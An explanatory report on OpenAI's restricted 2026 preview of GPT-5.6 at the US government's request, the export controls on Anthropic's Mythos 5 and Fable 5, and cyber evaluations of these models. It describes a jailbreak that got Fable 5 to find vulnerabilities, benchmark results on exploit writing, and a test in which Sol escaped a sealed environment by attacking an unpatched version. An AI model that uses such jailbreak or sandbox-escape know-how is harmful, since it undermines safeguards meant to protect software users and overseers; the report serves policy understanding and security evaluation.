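# OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request

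## What did OpenAI announce on 26 June 2026?

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced three new AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, but did not release them to the public. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the US government its plans and the models' abilities before the launch, and that the government had asked it to start with "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI did not name these organisations, but ABC News put their number at roughly 20 in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The limited preview, as OpenAI called it, lasted 13 days, until OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July through ChatGPT and its other products.

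Sol, the strongest of the three, is a frontier model, meaning it is among the most capable AI models of its time. When OpenAI announced it, the United States had no working procedure for reviewing such models before release. On 2 June, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which called for a voluntary review of the most capable models. The order gave agencies 60 days to design that review, and only 24 days had passed.

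### Three models at three prices

OpenAI introduced a new naming system for its models with GPT-5.6. The number gives the generation, and the names Sol, Terra and Luna refer to tiers of ability. OpenAI can update each tier on its own schedule.

| Model | Place in the range | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Flagship | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| Terra | Everyday work | $2.50 | $15.00 |
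| Luna | Fastest and cheapest | $1.00 | $6.00 |

Language models process text in units called tokens. In English, a token is usually a short word or part of a longer one. Customers pay one rate for the text they send (input) and a higher rate for the text the model writes back (output). If Sol reads 200,000 tokens of program code and writes 20,000 tokens of corrections, the job costs $1.60. For the same number of input and output tokens, Terra would cost 80 cents and Luna 32 cents.

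Sol cost the same as GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, which OpenAI had launched in April (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Ordinary customers therefore had to wait for the new flagship and for cheaper models roughly equivalent to what they already had.

During the limited preview, the trusted partners could use the models through Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing and repairing software, and through the API (application programming interface), which lets a partner's own programs send text to the models and receive answers. OpenAI charges for API use by the token. Quartz (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, added that some partners would get access through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for using AI models. ChatGPT did not offer GPT-5.6 until July.

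OpenAI could easily carry out the government's request because customers who use a model through an API or Codex never receive a copy of it. OpenAI can therefore grant or refuse access one account at a time. It could not limit access this way after releasing a model's files for anyone to download.

### The request and OpenAI's answer

The plan leaked before the announcement. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at a question-and-answer session that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group at the federal government's request. Two people familiar with the matter described the session to The Information, a technology news site. In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

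On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The stated reason was security. Axios also reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. The closest precedents are consistent with that claim. In April, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had given its Mythos model only to selected partners, but that was its own decision. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had already released both. It complied by switching them off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

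OpenAI received no such order. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, found the case notable because the company was complying with a request that was not legally binding.

OpenAI confirmed that the government had made a request, but referred only to "the U.S. government". The names of the two offices come from a single unnamed source who spoke to Axios. Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, also says the request came from the White House, citing an unnamed source, but does not say which office made it. A White House official told Gold that the administration was continuing to collaborate with AI companies on "shared approaches", without confirming or denying the details.

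OpenAI complied with the government's request and objected to it in the same paragraph of its announcement. It wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Cyber defenders, who look for flaws in software in order to fix them, are the most awkward case for the government, because a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to them for the same reason that it worries officials.

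OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. Meanwhile, it would work with the administration on the review that the executive order had called for, and on a process that could also be used for later models. Altman had similarly told staff that this was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI tied the phased launch directly to the lack of a review framework, and did what the government asked in the meantime.

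Further down in the announcement, OpenAI gave its own reasons for caution. It wrote that tests cannot capture every way people might use Sol or combine it with other tools, and it cited that uncertainty and the size of the jump in the model's abilities as grounds for stronger safeguards and "a phased release". These reasons are compatible with the government's request, but OpenAI did not say how it would have launched GPT-5.6 without that request.

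### How OpenAI usually releases a model

The launch of GPT-5.5 two months earlier is a good guide to OpenAI's normal practice. Before announcing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, and internal and external red teams attacked the model to find its weak points. OpenAI also rated the model under its Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. It published the results in a system card, a long safety report that accompanies each major model.

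OpenAI then quickly widened access to GPT-5.5, offering it to paying subscribers in ChatGPT and Codex from 23 April and through the API from 24 April. It explained that serving a model through the API requires different safeguards.

OpenAI had therefore given selected users early access before. With GPT-5.6, however, the government had a part in deciding who they were, and everyone else had to wait longer after the announcement. ChatGPT subscribers had received GPT-5.5 one day before API customers, but this time a few API and Codex customers came first, and ChatGPT users had to wait almost two weeks. Hardly anyone could buy the models in the meantime, although OpenAI had published their prices and a safety report, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

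The general release, which OpenAI announced on 9 July in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), looked much more like the April one. The company rolled the models out to ChatGPT, Codex and the API together over about 24 hours, at the prices it had set in June. Paying subscribers could use Sol in ordinary chats. Free users got Terra in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT for longer professional tasks.

### Exploits and jailbreaks

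The government's security concern was hacking. Almost all software contains flaws, called vulnerabilities, and an exploit is a working method of using one to break into a system. Breaking into well-defended software usually takes more than one flaw. To take over a computer through its web browser, for example, an attacker may need one flaw to read memory that should be off limits, another to run their own instructions, and a third to escape the sealed compartment in which the browser handles web pages.

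OpenAI calls the building blocks of such an attack "exploitation primitives" and the complete attack a "full-chain exploit". It tested Sol on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project that Google Chrome is built on. Sol found bugs and primitives but did not produce a working full-chain exploit by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below Critical, the highest cyber rating in its Preparedness Framework. That rating is reserved for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

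Companies train their models to refuse to help with attacks, and add other checks around the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what these safeguards should prevent. Some users disguise the purpose of a request, while others work up to it over a long conversation and adapt as the model responds. Many jailbreaks work only in one narrow setting, but a universal jailbreak works across many prompts or contexts, so once one person finds it, others can copy it.

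A model's skill with exploits endangers the public only to the extent that malicious people can use it, and if the model has safeguards, they usually need a jailbreak to do so. Officials who doubt the safeguards can take the cruder step of limiting who may use the model at all. The limited preview did this while testing of the safeguards continued.

### The government offices

The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity policy and strategy. Congress established it in 2021 within the Executive Office of the President, according to an archived White House page. Its director leads the coordination of cyber policy across federal departments, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*. Reuters, in *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), relayed a report that the office had already met OpenAI, Anthropic and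 the smaller developer Reflection AI on 19 May to brief them on the coming executive order.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy has the wider job of telling the president how scientific and technical developments affect domestic and international affairs, according to its entry in the federal government's public directory, *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*.

The Commerce Department controls exports, a power it used against Anthropic in June. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before the general release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed the model with Altman on 24 June, and according to Axios he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

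Executive Order 14409 put other bodies in charge of designing the future review: the Treasury; the National Security Agency, the military's agency for electronic intelligence and code-breaking; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian government networks and services such as power and water. These three must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The request to OpenAI came from offices with a consulting role in the planned system, and CAISI, which the order does not name, ran the tests. Gold reported that AI companies were confused about which agency was directing AI regulation.

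### Dates

Anthropic's dispute with the government overlapped with OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 but ended before the preview did. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, when GPT-5.6 was still in limited preview.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
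| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic disables both models for all customers | Anthropic |
| 24 June | Altman tells staff about the limited preview and discusses GPT-5.6 with Lutnick | The Information; Axios |
| 25 June | Altman sends staff a memo on the preview; the press reports the government's request | The Information; Axios |
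| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 and begins the limited preview | OpenAI |
| 26 June | Anthropic announces that it may again offer Mythos to certain partners | Cybersecurity Dive |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that the government has relaxed its export controls | Bove |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces late in the evening that the public launch will follow on 9 July | Axios |
| 9 July | OpenAI puts Sol, Terra and Luna on general release | OpenAI |

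## Why was the government worried about these models?

The government's concern began before GPT-5.6, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. In June, before the request to OpenAI became public, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of the model's successors off the market.

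### Mythos Preview

Earlier models could already find flaws, but they were poor at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, its next-best model. Both models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code on web pages. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, a step towards a full exploit.

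A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters the programs. The researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's best result was a single level 3 crash. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs.

Getting these results took little human skill. The researchers placed a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it work alone. They ran many copies at once on different files and had another copy discard trivial findings. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

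People had probably overlooked the OpenBSD flaw for so long because it combines two mistakes that are harmless separately. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which ranges of data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start. The second mistake could crash the machine, but only if the start of a range was both below one number and above a larger one, which looks impossible. Mythos Preview found that a start value far enough out of range would overflow the computer's arithmetic and make both comparisons true. An attacker could send such values to crash OpenBSD machines remotely and repeatedly.

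Two further findings help explain why officials took notice. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system overnight, and by morning it had produced a complete, working exploit. The model had also found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By the day of the announcement, software maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, so anyone else with a comparable model could have looked for the rest.

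Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work independently. Other companies were pursuing the same improvements, so their models would probably soon gain similar skills. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

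Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage for this work. Before selling models of this class widely, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them first on a less capable model. It was also discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive uses with US officials.

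### OpenAI's cyber models and early government testing

OpenAI answered with a different approach a week later, on 14 April, when it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for defensive security work. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026), the new version refused fewer security requests than the ordinary model and could look for malware and vulnerabilities in compiled software, the form in which most programs reach their users.

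OpenAI offered it through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February. Members prove their identity, for instance with a photo of a government-issued ID, and in return get fewer refusals when they use OpenAI's models for security work (Willison, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). OpenAI was now opening the programme to thousands of security professionals. In May it added GPT-5.5 and a limited preview of a more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

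Anthropic had kept its whole model from the public, whereas OpenAI sold a version with strong safeguards to everyone and a more permissive one to vetted defenders. At a demonstration in Washington for about 50 federal cyber defence staff, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued that this would bring advanced tools to more organisations, such as local water utilities (Axios, *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*). OpenAI also began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

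Government agencies were testing these systems well before the June executive order. Anthropic says its work with the government on pre-release testing goes back nearly two years, and it had a testing partnership with CAISI. The National Security Agency (NSA) was trying out Mythos Preview in April, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Their dispute began when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

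### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the Amazon report

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests or answers. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

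The government and Anthropic already had little trust in each other. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

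Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

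On 12 June the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. When the company did not, Lutnick called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction, to say that a letter imposing export controls was coming. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. A US official told Axios that Amodei called back that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Users lost access by about 10 pm.

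### The legal instrument

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules and lists. With an "is informed" letter, its Bureau of Industry and Security can privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited:

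- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations covers exports with an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

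Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because export rules treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home country. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The company switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

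Lawyers doubted that Commerce had this power, because Fable 5's users, like OpenAI's API customers, never receive a copy of the model. The bureau had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's likely reply that foreigners could copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The essay finds this reply weak because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled programs, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them.

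Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. By then, four members of Congress, two from each party, had written to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act, and whether other available models had the same abilities (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

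### What each side said

Officials said they acted on evidence and only after Anthropic had turned down a chance to settle the matter. They had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", a White House official said in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*. Another official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to pull Fable 5. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote on X that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as not serious and refused to fix it. Kessler later told the committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on Jassy's phone call.

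Anthropic described a much shorter and vaguer warning. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, gave it 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard in use has such gaps.

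Anthropic later published tests to support this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities Fable 5 had identified. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

Both sides agree that Anthropic called the jailbreak minor, and many outside experts shared that view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and saw no risk beyond what other public models already posed. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. These critics did not dispute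 that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, but Moussouris and Stamos had concluded that Amazon's method did not unlock that skill.

Officials may have had concerns that fixing a jailbreak would not resolve. On 12 June, one official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

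Sacks argued more broadly that Anthropic had brought the scrutiny on itself. He said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April "and basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", and had "spiked the cortisol level" of everyone there (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In October 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to shape regulation in its own favour. But he denied that the quarrel with the Pentagon had played any part in the export controls.

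The charge may partly explain the timing of the government's concern. Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a turning point for security, and officials later compared other models with it. But Sacks himself conceded "some truth" in the warning, and the NSA had been able to try the model for itself. He also did not welcome every restriction that followed. After the request to OpenAI, he warned that departing from a pro-innovation strategy would put the country in peril, as Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Trump said on 19 June that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a security threat, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

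### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where its technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. A US official told Axios that the company first tried to show that it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with the official's account of the talks.

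The government first eased its restrictions on 26 June, the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. In a second letter, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list of approved organisations included more than 100 US institutions, among them companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

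Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards had come back before the heavily guarded one. Officials may have trusted a list of approved users more than safeguards, which would explain both that order and why they wanted a list for GPT-5.6.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for its foreign partners.

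Anthropic also promised to let officials test any future model that clearly advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, before release, and to assign its own staff to help. It said it would report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government tests. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If companies and officials had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about Amazon's report in the same terms.

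### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

At first the restrictions seemed to be a problem only for Anthropic. In mid-June a US official told The Information that the administration was unlikely to force similar limits on other AI companies, Reuters reported in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. An official told Axios that this was because no other model had reached Mythos's level, but that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration to make sure the government's own defences were ready.

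GPT-5.6 reportedly reached that level. A source familiar with the matter said both OpenAI and the administration regarded it as "on par" with Mythos, especially in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity News (2026) gave this as the reason for the request. The explanation fits what officials had said two weeks earlier, but neither the White House nor OpenAI confirmed it publicly. The models may also be less evenly matched than this suggests, since Roytburg and Nolan reported that Sol appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5.

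But the models' abilities alone do not explain the government's choices. On 22 June, two days before Altman told his staff about the limited preview, OpenAI released an update of GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit real software vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports scores of 83.1% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 66.6% for its Opus 4.6. Yet OpenAI's update met far less political resistance than Anthropic's models, as Axios observed in *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

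The most likely difference is the audience. OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted security specialists, but intended GPT-5.6 for everyone who uses ChatGPT. However, Commerce restricted Mythos 5 even though it, too, had gone only to selected partners. Officials had other reasons for concern in that case, including the disputed access list and the suspected Chinese connection. No similar complaint about OpenAI's customers has become public.

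## What could the three models do, and what safeguards did they have?

Sol nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on an exploit-writing test, while Terra and Luna were clearly weaker. OpenAI published most of the evidence in its preview system card on 26 June. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) updated that report on 9 July and added results from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

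### The High and Critical ratings

The Preparedness Framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research. A model can reach two levels in each area, High and then Critical.

A model rates High for cyber if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model rates Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits of every severity for them. It also rates Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

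OpenAI rated Sol, Terra and Luna High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but below High for self-improvement. It had never before given a High rating to the smaller models of a family. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity but released it to the public in April, so the rating alone does not explain the limited preview.

The biology rating was partly a precaution. A High rating in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help with a known threat. The models passed OpenAI's warning level on three of four laboratory troubleshooting tests, but two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. They fell short on all three biological design tests that OpenAI uses for the Critical level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that Sol beat every earlier model on three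 of its four knowledge tests.

### Four hacking tests

OpenAI ran its cyber tests with reduced safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. OpenAI published these scores at the general release:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 96.7% | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.1% | not given |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 57.7% | 48.9% | 45.8% | not given |
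| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 47.9% | 74.2% |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 23.2% | 12.4% | 15.1% | not given |

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a program or take it apart to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI chose 63 public challenges that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. All three new models cleared the High threshold, which supports giving them the same rating. But Sol solved almost every challenge, so the test cannot measure how much stronger it is than the other two. On CVE-Bench, where models probe web applications remotely without seeing the source code, the GPT-5.6 models did only slightly better than their predecessors.

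SEC-Bench Pro measures how well a model can find 183 known flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The model receives an old version of the source code and a broad hint about the type of flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader also runs that input on repaired versions to check that the model found the intended flaw rather than causing some other crash. Even Luna narrowly beat GPT-5.5 on this benchmark.

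Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit flaws that have already been found. For each of 41 known V8 flaws, the model gets a short description, the faulty code and the later repair, and tries to build an exploit. The grader checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own instructions. The model makes five attempts at each flaw and gets credit for every milestone it reaches in any of them. Sol's score of 73.5% therefore means that it reached an average of about 12 of the 16 milestones per flaw, not that it took control in 73.5% of cases.

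The comparison with Anthropic is based on ExploitBench, where OpenAI said in June that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third of the output tokens. Needing fewer tokens lets an attacker or defender make more attempts in the same time, though the money saved also depends on each company's prices. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored higher than both, at 78%. The scores support the reported view that GPT-5.6 was "on par" with Mythos, but only for exploiting flaws that have already been found.

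Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created ExploitGym with OpenAI and other AI companies. Its 869 challenges cover flaws in ordinary programs (502), V8 (181) and the core of the Linux operating system (186). Each challenge gives the model an input that triggers a security flaw. To get any credit, the model must turn this input into a working exploit that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a flag from a restricted machine. A second model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

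With a two-hour limit, Sol solved 24.9% of the ExploitGym challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 15.1%. OpenAI called this almost double, but the increase is about two thirds. With six hours, Sol reached the 33.7% in the table. A user who pays for longer runs can therefore solve considerably more challenges with the same model, so any single score understates what a patient attacker might achieve.

### Why OpenAI rated Sol below Critical

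The tests described so far use known flaws. To judge whether Sol was Critical, OpenAI needed to see it attack current, well-protected software, so it used an internal evaluation called VulnLMP. Sol received the source code of widely used programs, including the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and could pursue many lines of investigation at once for days. OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead. For stronger claims, it required evidence that a separate checking system could reproduce.

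Sol found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained partial control, for example by reading or changing memory. One of the flaws that gave it partial control was one GPT-5.5 had used only to crash the program. But Sol never produced a complete working exploit. According to OpenAI, it searched widely enough but was poor at choosing which leads to pursue further and at turning crashes into control.

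OpenAI took this failure as evidence against a Critical rating. The argument is reasonable but limited, because a model may fail under one set of conditions and succeed under another. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. The result also does not show that Sol was weaker than Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview wrote its 181 Firefox exploits for known flaws in a single component, which is easier than breaking through a whole browser from scratch.

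### Outside tests of hacking skill

Irregular, which tests how well AI models can attack computer systems, found a smaller advance than ExploitBench suggests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a new test, FrontierCyber, which uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model gets a goal but no hint about where to look. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, and none of the nine in the hardest group. GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205.

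These 19 successes were real break-ins under controlled conditions. Sol found a flaw in a widely used database that let a user with read-only access take over the server. Irregular estimated that this work would have taken an experienced specialist several days. Sol also found a flaw in fully updated phones from a major manufacturer. Irregular reported the flaws to the companies and organisations responsible. It also noted that GPT-5.5 had found the most severe flaws too, and that each success cost about the same with Sol as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

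In another case, Sol had to escape from a sealed environment for running code. It noticed that the developers had added a fix to the public source code 55 minutes before the test began, worked out what the fix was for, and attacked the version that still lacked it. Sol escaped within five hours of the fix being published, and users received the fixed version four days later. An attacker with such a model could strike after a fix is published but before users install it, a period that used to be safer because exploits took longer to write.

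Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on Irregular's two other test sets. It solved seven of 11 longer attack scenarios, one more than GPT-5.5, and both models solved all 22 shorter tasks at least once. Irregular concluded that Sol was slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, but still couldn't reliably run many kinds of operation from start to finish and was weak against well-protected targets. This fits OpenAI's rating, because Sol could sometimes use unknown flaws to break into real systems, but a Critical rating requires doing so across many well-protected ones.

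AISI found a larger improvement over GPT-5.5, mainly in long attacks. On its hardest short tasks, Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%, but each score had a margin of error of about ten points, so the difference was not clear. Sol completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Sol did not complete an attack on a second network with stronger protections, though it came within two steps of the end in three of ten attempts.

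AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone directed it to attack. The simulations are easier than real networks because nobody defends them, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers made sure they can be completed.

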